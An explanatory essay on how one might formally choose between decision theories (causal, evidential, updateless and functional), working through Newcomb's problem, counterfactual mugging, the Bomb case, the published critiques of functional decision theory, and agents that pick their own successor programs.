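# How to formalise the choice of a decision theory, and whether idealised reflection can define the right one

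## What it means to choose a decision theory

A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs, preferences and options and returns the option the agent should choose. Specialists disagree about which rule is correct, so anyone who wants to follow one must first choose between them, and there is no accepted formal account of how to do so. Some researchers compare the theories by performance. Others ask which theory an agent would install in its successor, or define the right theory as the one a person would endorse after idealised reflection, meaning thinking for as long and as well as needed. All these proposals draw on a small set of puzzle cases in which the leading theories lead to different choices.

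The orthodox view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is that under uncertainty an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value by the agent's own lights. To find that value one lists the possible outcomes o of an act a, multiplies the utility of each outcome (a number for how much the agent wants it) by its probability if the agent performs the act, and adds up the products:

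EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The main theories disagree about how to interpret the word "if" in this formula. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why the interpretation matters with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she should not study because, pass or fail, she will have more fun if she hasn't. Her mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same either way. Schwarz gives her a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not, with utilities of 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying −0.6. The theories agree on this result because studying both helps to cause a pass and is evidence of one. They disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

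### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard case of this sort, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed one-boxing. The agent knows all this, and also knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this figure.

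| | Predictor guessed one-boxing | Predictor guessed two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. Its "if" is ordinary conditional probability, so the chance of finding the million is 99% given one-boxing and 1% given two-boxing. If dollars stand for utility, the two acts have these values:

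One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor need not be nearly this good. With these prizes EDT favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, so the probability p that the box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the box holds, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

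Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that a friend who had looked inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it. Schwarz reports a comparison between the wealthy one-boxers and business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but did not become rich by flying business class.

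These arguments partly depend on the theories they are used to support. The argument from the friend relies on a causal comparison, in which the contents of the box are the same whichever act is chosen, while the argument from the record of past players relies on an evidential one, in which the contents vary with the act. Someone who finds either argument decisive has therefore already chosen between a causal and an evidential reading of "if".

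EDT also has an awkward case. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. In Schwarz's version, the agent assigns an 80% chance of cancer given that she smokes and 20% given that she does not, values a cigarette at 1 and loses 10 if she has cancer. EDT values smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so she abstains, although abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that enough self-knowledge removes the problem, because an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more about her genes by smoking. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that this solution can yield a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for anyone drawn to EDT by its usual answer to that problem.

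### Policies, priors and counterfactual mugging

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, some defenders of CDT concede that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box in Newcomb's problem before the predictor arrives, but still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose. This position distinguishes the value of an act from the value of a plan that includes it.

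A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The prior is the state of belief, before those observations, from which one evaluates a policy. Updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the best policy as judged from a fixed prior, and the agent follows it whatever it learns. The theory comes from Wei Dai's online post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

Counterfactual mugging, from Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*, is the case that separates UDT from both older theories. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. (Nesov's original swaps heads and tails.) The agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss, too late to sign a contract about it. The coin has come up heads, and Omega is asking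 for the $100.

Judged from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged after the agent has seen heads, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit at all, because the branch with the $10,000 did not happen. Agents who follow CDT refuse, since paying causes only a loss. Agents who follow EDT refuse too, since they have already taken account of heads, and the news that they paid would be news of a loss. An agent who follows UDT pays.

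Dai models the case as a short computer program. In the heads branch the program runs the agent's decision procedure, and in the tails branch it runs Omega's prediction of what that procedure would do on heads. The agent looks for the output that gives the best average over both branches, and never sets the probability of tails to zero. The same approach leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's model of the agent nearly always matches the agent's own output.

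Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses the best policy can always choose to respond to each observation as an updating agent would, but an updating agent cannot always follow the best policy. So the policy-chooser never does worse and sometimes does better. The argument works if "better" means better on average, as judged from the prior. An agent that has seen heads, and cares only about how much money it ends up with, can accept every step and still ask why that average should matter to it now.

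Following the best policy also requires choosing a prior. Caspian, a commenter on Nesov's post, imagined a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise. The paying policy is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and the refusing policy $10,000 × q, so refusing is better once q exceeds about 33%. If the prior is the agent's state of belief before it met anyone, UDT recommends paying only when that prior makes No-mega sufficiently unlikely, even if the agent is now facing Omega.

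### Logical uncertainty and logical time

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not computed, such as a distant digit of pi. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Dai called the treatment of logical uncertainty an open problem and filled the gap in his theory with an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". This matters for decision theory because an agent's own decision is a fact of this kind. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes a deterministic decision procedure f facing a problem x. If f(x) = b, then considering the alternative c means asking what would follow if f(x) = c, which is mathematically false. The agent can take the alternative seriously because it has not yet finished computing f(x).

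Logical time is the order in which logical facts are worked out, as distinct from clock time. An agent early in logical time has computed little. Demski's *Logical Time* gives the example of a chess player who considers moving a bishop, imagines playing on and losing, and decides against the move. The real game depends on the imagined one, so it comes later in logical time. More exactly, Demski suggests picturing a machine that proves every theorem in some order, such as by length of proof, with a theorem's place in that order as its time. On this view, a predictor tries to get later in logical time than the thing it predicts, even when it makes its prediction years earlier by the clock. Demski offers the notion as an aid to intuition and warns against taking it too seriously. It has no agreed formal definition, so arguments that rely on it are also imprecise.

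### Candidates, standard and reasoner

A formal account of choosing a decision theory must specify the candidates, the standard for comparing them, and the reasoner who applies it.

Specifying the candidate theories takes some work. CDT has several formulations, by Robert Stalnaker, Brian Skyrms, David Lewis and others, which agree in ordinary cases but can differ when their background assumptions fail. UDT needs a prior, as the No-mega case shows. It also needs an account of what would follow if the agent's algorithm returned a different output. Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that no fully satisfactory formalisation of this existed. Comparing "CDT" with "UDT" may therefore mean comparing one precise rule with a sketch of another.

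The standard causes the deepest trouble. An obvious suggestion is to adopt whichever theory has the highest expected payoff, and Topper recommends something close to it: leave the metaphysics aside and go with the theory that maximises expected utility most effectively. But adopting a theory is itself an act, and expected payoff depends on how one evaluates acts. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem stands before the boxes, which the predictor has already filled or left empty, and asks which theory to run for this one choice. Running EDT means taking one box and running CDT means taking both, so the earlier figures carry over:

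| How the agent values running a theory | Running EDT | Running CDT |
|---|---|---|
| By the news it brings | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| By what it causes, if the box is full with probability p | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

EDT comes out ahead by $979,000 in the top row, and CDT comes out ahead by $1,000 in the bottom row. The agent must choose a row before using the table, but EDT and CDT differ on which row to choose. This circularity is central to the subject, because the standard for choosing between decision theories usually contains a way of evaluating choices, which is what is in dispute. Soares and Fallenstein state the general point that the instruction to maximise expected utility does not identify a best action without a method for working out what would happen under each action.

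One could look for a standard with no such method built in, but the familiar standards tend to be either neutral in this way or decisive, not both. The axioms of rational preference, such as the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, are too neutral to decide the matter. In 1999 James Joyce proved a very general theorem that derives an expected-utility rule from constraints on preference, and the rule is causal or evidential depending on how one interprets its probabilities. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the issue between CDT and EDT either. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) reach a similar conclusion about the popular advice to pick the theory that "wins", which they think gives very little guidance without substantive assumptions about what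 winning is. None of this proves that a standard cannot be both neutral and decisive.

A formal account has to specify the reasoner because the same standard gives different results depending on who applies it and when. A person who applies expected payoff to counterfactual mugging values the paying policy at $4,950 before the toss and, with the same utilities, at −$100 after seeing heads. If Omega used a digit of pi instead of the coin, two people with identical evidence could disagree because one of them had computed the digit. So the account must specify how much the reasoner has computed as well as what the reasoner has seen. A reasoner who has computed almost nothing may not understand the candidate theories well enough to judge them, but one who has computed everything already knows the digit and no longer has the uncertainty that made paying look like a good policy.

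## The dispute over functional decision theory as an example of how researchers argue

Researchers argue for one decision theory over another without a neutral standard for choosing between them, and the dispute over functional decision theory (FDT) is a well-documented example. FDT ranks each possible output of the agent's decision function by what would happen if the function gave that output wherever anyone computes or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a replacement for both CDT and EDT. Two academic philosophers then criticised it in detail. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published much of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended major revisions, and the journal's editors rejected the paper. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, added further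 objections. Defenders of FDT replied in the comments on both posts.

### The case for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The agent knows that her twin reasons exactly as she does. An agent who follows CDT defects, since her choice has no effect on her twin's. An agent who follows FDT treats her choice as the output of a function that her twin is also computing, so she compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates.

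The authors call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because they compute the same function. A good predictor in Newcomb's problem computes something like the agent's own decision function, so FDT recommends one-boxing. A gene that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes doesn't compute anyone's decision, so FDT permits smoking. In their standard forms, neither CDT nor EDT gives both answers.

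FDT also gives unusual advice to agents who already know what the predictor did. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if convinced she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent values her life at $1,000,000. Once in the city, agents who follow CDT or EDT have no reason to pay. They know this in advance and can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them to die. Agents who follow FDT pay, and they also take only one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and they can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure, so nobody should pay the driver but take both boxes.

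They give three arguments for one-boxing with transparent boxes. The first is that agents who follow CDT or EDT would commit to one-boxing if they had advance notice, so it should be rational to act as if they had committed. The second is that an agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the box's contents, although a rational agent should never expect information to hurt her. The third, which they rely on most, is that followers of FDT end up with more utility.

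### Verdicts on cases

Schwarz's first objection is to FDT's verdict on blackmail. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people's reactions threatens to reveal a man's ruinous secret unless he pays one dollar. The man will never be in such a situation again. According to FDT, he should refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

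MacAskill's case, Bomb, has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she wrote that she had predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict the agent's actions again.

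CDT and EDT tell her to take Right. FDT tells her to take Left, because if her decision function had produced "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have produced it too, and the box would have been empty. Judged from before the prediction, a policy of taking Right costs $100, while a policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing

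$100 ÷ 10⁻²⁴ = $10²⁶

Both sides can accept this calculation. They disagree about whether it should guide someone who is looking at the bomb.

A defender of functional decision theory can respond to an intuitive verdict against it by explaining why the intuition is unreliable or by arguing that the case is underspecified. Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, compared the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter suspected that tiny risks of horrible outcomes confuse people whatever their decision theory. He thought most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried the same minute chance of burning to death. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. But the agent would still see that Left costs $1,000 and Right costs $100, so a supporter of CDT would still take Right.

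A third commenter asked what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, an agent who sees one can conclude that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT also recommends Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb too, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person, and her choosing Left may keep the bomb out of the box. Even then, someone who cares only about her own survival could take Right, reasoning that she loses nothing by doing so if she is a simulation and avoids the bomb if she is real. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by specifying that the predictor considers exactly the situation in which the agent sees a bomb in Left, and FDT still recommends Left.

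Supporters of FDT have their own cases against CDT. In one from Yudkowsky and Soares, Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin that gives her a 50% chance of escaping. They argue that an agent who follows CDT will decline, because she compares her options as if Death's location were independent of her choice, which would give her at least a 50% chance of escaping without the coin. They call this wildly irrational. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists don't think CDT gets such cases wrong.

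### General principles

MacAskill also uses Bomb to support a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would yield should choose the act with the highest payoff. Someone who is certain that Left contains a bomb violates the principle by taking Left.

Defenders looked for cases in which violating the principle seems right. One is the hitchhiker who has reached the city and is certain that paying will only cost her $1,000. A commenter from MIRI offered another. A good predictor proposes a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1, but the predictor pays only if it expects that the agent would have paid after losing. Being disposed to pay is worth

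0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

An agent who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs won't pay after losing, so she never collects. MacAskill can grant that being disposed to pay is good and still deny that paying is the right act. Both sides are adjusting principles and verdicts to fit each other, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Defenders of functional decision theory give up the intuitive verdict on Bomb to keep the one on the hitchhiker, and MacAskill does the reverse.

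Schwarz appeals to more abstract principles, asking supporters of FDT which of the constraints on preference behind theorems like Joyce's they reject. He also doubts that FDT is well defined, because it requires the agent to reason from a mathematically false supposition about her own decision function. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from such a supposition, so it would be true both that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing and that it would contain a million.

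A precise theory of reasoning from impossible suppositions would meet this objection. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't have one, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be false. Demski cites logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, as substantial progress. But he accepts that it doesn't yet provide the account of impossible suppositions that FDT needs.

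MacAskill's related objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical object computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign has the opposite meaning there, and different functions if it has the same meaning. FDT's advice about Newcomb's problem would then depend on how one chose to interpret the predictor. Demski replies that other theories also require facts about what physical objects compute, including any theory on which a mind's experiences depend on the computation it performs.

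### Who ends up richer

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a parent should hide decision theory textbooks from a daughter, in case learning the "correct" theory made her do worse in life. Schwarz answers that it depends on which agents one compares. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do better, and among people who can already see the million in a transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. FDT agents do better when one also counts how often each kind of agent gets into each situation.

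Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the blackmail problem shows how the two comparisons differ. The blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to cause $1,000,000 in damage. She targets everyone who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of those who would refuse.

| | Agents who pay | Agents who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss before anyone sends a letter | $1,000 | $900 |
| Loss once the letter has arrived | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

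FDT uses the top row and recommends refusing even after the letter has arrived. If the error rate rose above 0.1%, the average loss from refusing would exceed $1,000 and FDT would recommend paying.

Replying to a commenter, Schwarz preferred to compare results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose, but admitted that he couldn't prove this test more adequate. He also offered a case called Procreation, in which a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The man values even a miserable existence highly, and if FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children, and he has a worse life than someone in his position who follows CDT. Schwarz and the commenter disagreed, in effect, about whether the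 comparison should include people who were never born. The commenter replied that FDT still wins, because it makes agents less likely never to exist, but Schwarz could see no meaningful statistical sense in which that was so.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand, but they have no formal definition of fairness. Demski prefers UDT's standard, which is expected value as judged from the prior that defines the problem. MacAskill objected with the example of someone choosing between sandwiches. According to her prior she preferred avocado, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus, so she should choose hummus. Demski answered that the best policy, even according to the prior, is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like. This answers the sandwich example, where the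 best policy and the best act coincide, but it gives MacAskill no reason to care about the prior in Bomb, where they differ.

### Whether the two sides answer different questions

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are partly answering different questions. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players need other rules to achieve it, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for acts, while much of the case for FDT concerns which procedure an agent should run. He suggests applying CDT to acts and dispositions separately, as some of its defenders already do in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of FDT by changing what the agent wants. For example, a CDT agent with a vengeful streak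 will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

A defender of FDT has to answer that the two questions are connected. Demski holds that the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best actions. The distinction clarifies this claim but doesn't refute it. Demski also counts it against CDT and EDT that agents using them would often choose to use FDT instead for later problems. MacAskill thinks the best decision procedure depends heavily on what the world is like and how much the agent can compute, and will be much messier than any of the three theories.

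The disagreement isn't simply between academic philosophers and everyone else. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of an essay collection, the contributor Greene explores a "success-first" approach that judges decision theories by how well they bring about what is valuable. When he applies it to dispositions, it recommends one-boxing even with transparent boxes.

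### A survey and a concrete scenario

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives figures on Newcomb's problem from a 2020 survey of philosophers, in which 714 respondents skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it. The online post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* adds figures for specialists in decision theory.

| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who answered | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
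| Decision theory specialists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

A further 31% of the larger group gave some other answer, though respondents could endorse more than one answer. The specialists' majority for two boxes is large, but about ten of the 48 favour one box. It is hard to know whether argument produced the majority, since people with causal intuitions may be more likely to enter the field or stay in it. The survey covered only the standard problem, so it does not show what respondents think of FDT.

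Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that there is no consensus because the problem hasn't been described concretely. He argues that ordinary statistical patterns in people's behaviour would make a predictor accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. He specifies that participants have ample time to think after the boxes are filled, take part only once, and care only about the money. Nothing they notice while deliberating, such as an initial inclination towards one box, should change how accurate they think the predictor is. He concludes that taking both boxes is rational in such scenarios.

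He reaches the opposite conclusion for a nearly perfect predictor. Such accuracy, he argues, would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and on a functionalist view of consciousness the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it wasn't the real person. Taking one box might then cause the predictor to fill the box. Suppose a participant thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation or the real person, and wants the real person to have the money either way. By CDT's own reckoning, one-boxing is better by

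0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every scenario.

This narrows the dispute but does not fully settle it. MacAskill had imagined a predictor who relied on the tendency of Scots to take one box and the English to take two, and several defenders of FDT agreed that one should take both boxes in that case. They and Neal may therefore agree about many realistic predictors. A committed supporter of EDT, however, can accept every detail of Neal's scenario and still take one box, because one-boxing remains better news. Neal hopes that the right choice will be clear to everyone once the scenario is concrete, so his argument again relies on a verdict about a case. His argument about simulations also requires the simulated participant to care about money that someone else will receive, much as one reply to Bomb depended on whether the agent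 cared about her copies.

### Wei Dai and metaphilosophy

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, thinks MIRI may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented this line of thought as a source of new puzzles. He isn't sure that UDT is on the right track.

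One of his puzzles concerns indexical values, which are preferences about what happens to oneself, such as wanting to survive rather than have an identical copy survive. People seem to have such values, but UDT ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another puzzle is how people could apply the theory, because UDT assumes that an agent can access its own source code and work out mathematically how its decisions relate to those of others, which humans can't do.

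A third puzzle bears on the argument about who ends up richer. Suppose most agents in a population follow UDT or something similar, a few follow CDT, and nobody knows who is who. Random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma. The UDT agents cooperate, because their partners probably reason as they do, and the CDT agents defect. With the payoffs from the twin case, a defector gets $1,000 more than a cooperator whichever kind of partner they meet, so the CDT agents do better on average. Dai asks what this implies. As far as he knows, nobody has a definitive solution to any of the problems on his list.

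He has mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical problems get solved. The puzzles on his list suggest why this reasoning has no formal description. A decision theory takes an agent's values and alternatives as given, but several of the puzzles are about what those values and alternatives are, so no decision theory can solve them by its own calculations.

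One could try to describe the reasoning with probability theory instead, by assigning a probability to each decision theory and revising it after considering Bomb. This requires estimating how likely people would be to find taking Left absurd if FDT were correct. A critic who trusts the intuition would set that probability low, so Bomb would count heavily against FDT, while a defender who thinks that people misjudge tiny risks would set it high, so Bomb would count for little. The formula for revising probabilities doesn't determine this estimate, so researchers would have to settle it by the same kind of argument they were trying to formalise.

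## An agent that chooses its own successor

One way to formalise the choice of a decision theory is to treat it as an ordinary act. At some time T, an agent picks the program it will run from then on, ranking the programs by the theory it follows at T. Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Brian Skyrms with observing that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. This approach needs no neutral standard, but the answer depends on the theory the agent starts with.

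### What a follower of CDT picks

Suppose a CDT agent will play Newcomb's problem twice, with the usual prizes each time. The early predictor scanned the agent the day before T, worked out which program it would pick and how that program would choose, and accordingly filled her opaque box or left it empty. The late predictor will scan the new program the day after T, work out how it will choose, and fill her own opaque box or leave it empty. Both are right 99% of the time.

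At T the agent compares programs by what picking them would cause. As in the single game, the probability p that the early predictor's box is full is the same for every program, so one that takes both boxes there is worth $1,000 more. The late predictor has not looked yet. Installing a program that one-boxes against her gives a 99% chance of causing her to fill the box, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 in that game and two-boxing $11,000. Adding the two games together gives these totals:

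| Program | Value at T, by CDT |
|---|---|
| One box against both predictors | $1,000,000 × p + $990,000 |
| One box against the early predictor, two against the late one | $1,000,000 × p + $11,000 |
| Two boxes against the early predictor, one against the late one | $1,000,000 × p + $991,000 |
| Two boxes against both predictors | $1,000,000 × p + $12,000 |

The third program comes out best whatever p is. It is commonly called "Son of CDT", which is also the title of its entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia. The early predictor has probably foreseen this choice and left her box empty, so p is about 1% and the agent can expect $1,001,000 from the two games. An agent predictably disposed to take one box in both games would average $1,980,000. The agent can know both figures at T and still pick the third program, because no program it installs now will change yesterday's scan.

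If the agent had been able to choose two days earlier, both scans would have come after its choice, and it would have picked a program that one-boxes against both predictors. Son-of-CDT therefore depends on when the agent chooses, or more strictly on what that choice can causally affect. A predictor who fills her box after T but relies on a scan from before T counts as early, because the choice at T can't alter the scan. Arbital adds that any further programs Son-of-CDT writes will keep the same cut-off.

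Soares and Fallenstein show the same dependence in a prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent is about to be copied and will then play against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, the copy will share whatever program it adopts. It therefore expects 2 from becoming a cooperator and 1 from staying as it is, so it stops following CDT. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it assigns a fixed probability q to its copy cooperating. It then expects 2q from cooperating and 2q + 1 from defecting, so it leaves itself unchanged. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but after the copying it ignores the link between its program and its copy's, because it can no longer cause the copy to cooperate.

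This can be expensive. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, a researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If it were the kind of agent that takes this chance, he could tell from the original code and would not release the virus. But according to CDT, his prediction is causally independent of what the agent does now. If he has predicted payment, he will release the virus whether or not the agent rewrites itself, and rewriting will make the agent lose $150 million instead of $100 million. An agent that is sure he has predicted payment would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Acting sooner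 doesn't help, because the original code predates every choice the agent has made.

A supporter of CDT can borrow Neal's argument that the agent might be the predictor's simulation, in which case its choice can still affect what the early predictor puts in the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this idea to Newcomb-like problems in general, including by a method that doesn't model the world as running simulations. They look for reasonable beliefs about one's own place in the world under which CDT agrees with the policy that looked best beforehand. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT permits include that one. An agent with such beliefs might have no reason to replace CDT. But this depends largely on the agent's beliefs about where it is, and a CDT agent that is sure it isn't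 a simulation will still pick Son-of-CDT.

### Self-endorsement as a fixed point

If we hold fixed the agent's beliefs, its preferences, the problems it expects to face and the programs on offer, then each decision theory D leads the agent to choose a theory at T, written F(D). D is self-endorsing if F(D) = D, meaning that D is a fixed point of F. To allow for ties, we need the slightly weaker condition that the agent ranks no other program strictly above its own.

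CDT fails this test whenever the agent expects to meet predictors who will scan it after T. EDT fails it too. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, an EDT agent would want a successor that pays Omega, although the agent itself would refuse to pay after seeing heads.

An agent that follows UDT has less reason to switch to another theory. When it chooses a successor, it still evaluates its options from the same prior, and its policy already covers every later observation. The best successor would therefore carry out the best policy, which the agent was going to carry out anyway. This argument assumes that the agent can identify the best policy and that nobody rewards or punishes it for how it reaches its decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If a billionaire paid enough to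 agents that decide this way, followers of CDT, EDT and UDT would all switch to it.

UDT also needs the right account of what depends on the agent's choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that chooses whole policies but still evaluates them by their causal consequences. It gives the right answer in ordinary blackmail, where the blackmailer's prediction depends causally on the policy, but it still recommends paying in Retro Blackmail.

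Passing the test doesn't prove that a theory is correct. A rule that says "when choosing a decision theory, pick this rule, and otherwise take the first option in the alphabet" passes trivially. Son-of-CDT also passes. An agent that follows it and is offered another choice of program a year after T still judges the options by what can be traced causally to the choice at T, so it keeps Son-of-CDT and remains willing to pay retro-blackmailers. Each date on which a follower of CDT might have chosen gives another such fixed point, and these differ on which predictors to one-box against, so they can't all be correct. Applying F repeatedly is one way to model reflection, but an agent that starts from CDT reaches Son-of-CDT and stays there.

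### Whether a theory has to endorse itself

Failing might count against a theory even if passing proves little, but the philosopher Derek Parfit denied that it does. Parfit (1984) discusses the self-interest theory, on which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. The hitchhiker problem comes from this discussion. In Parfit's version, the stranded man never does what he believes will be worse for him, so he can't convince the driver that he will pay. The theory implies that he should become trustworthy if he can, and so become disposed to act in ways that are irrational by its own standard.

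Parfit argues that the theory doesn't fail in its own terms. Under the theory, the man has one aim, that his life go as well as possible, and being someone who always follows the theory is not part of that aim. If he changes as it recommends, his life goes better. A theory would be "self-effacing" if it implied that everyone should believe some other theory, but it could still be true. Parfit sees no reason to assume that the truth about rationality is simpler than this.

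Parfit gives an example that draws on the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and he begs the robber to go on torturing him. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has little choice but to flee. Parfit says that on any plausible theory, it was rational to take the drug, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

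Parfit also argues that when a theory recommends believing a different theory, this is no evidence that the different theory is true. Suppose the self-interest theory recommends that people believe they should keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. That belief conflicts with the theory, so it is false if the theory is true, and if the theory is false, its recommendation is no reason to accept the belief. The same argument applies to CDT and Son-of-CDT. The two conflict once a late predictor has filled her box, and CDT's earlier recommendation of Son-of-CDT does not show that one-boxing is right.

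Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. Yudkowsky calls the underlying requirement reflective consistency, meaning that an agent able to rewrite its way of making decisions should not want to. Some causal decision theorists, such as Burgess and Joyce, accept that CDT recommends its own replacement for future problems and hold that this inconsistency over time is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather keep the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best normative theory endorses. They give CDT credit because its flaws can be identified by applying CDT itself, but they don't think a theory that recommends abandoning it as soon as possible is a strong candidate for the theory of rational choice.

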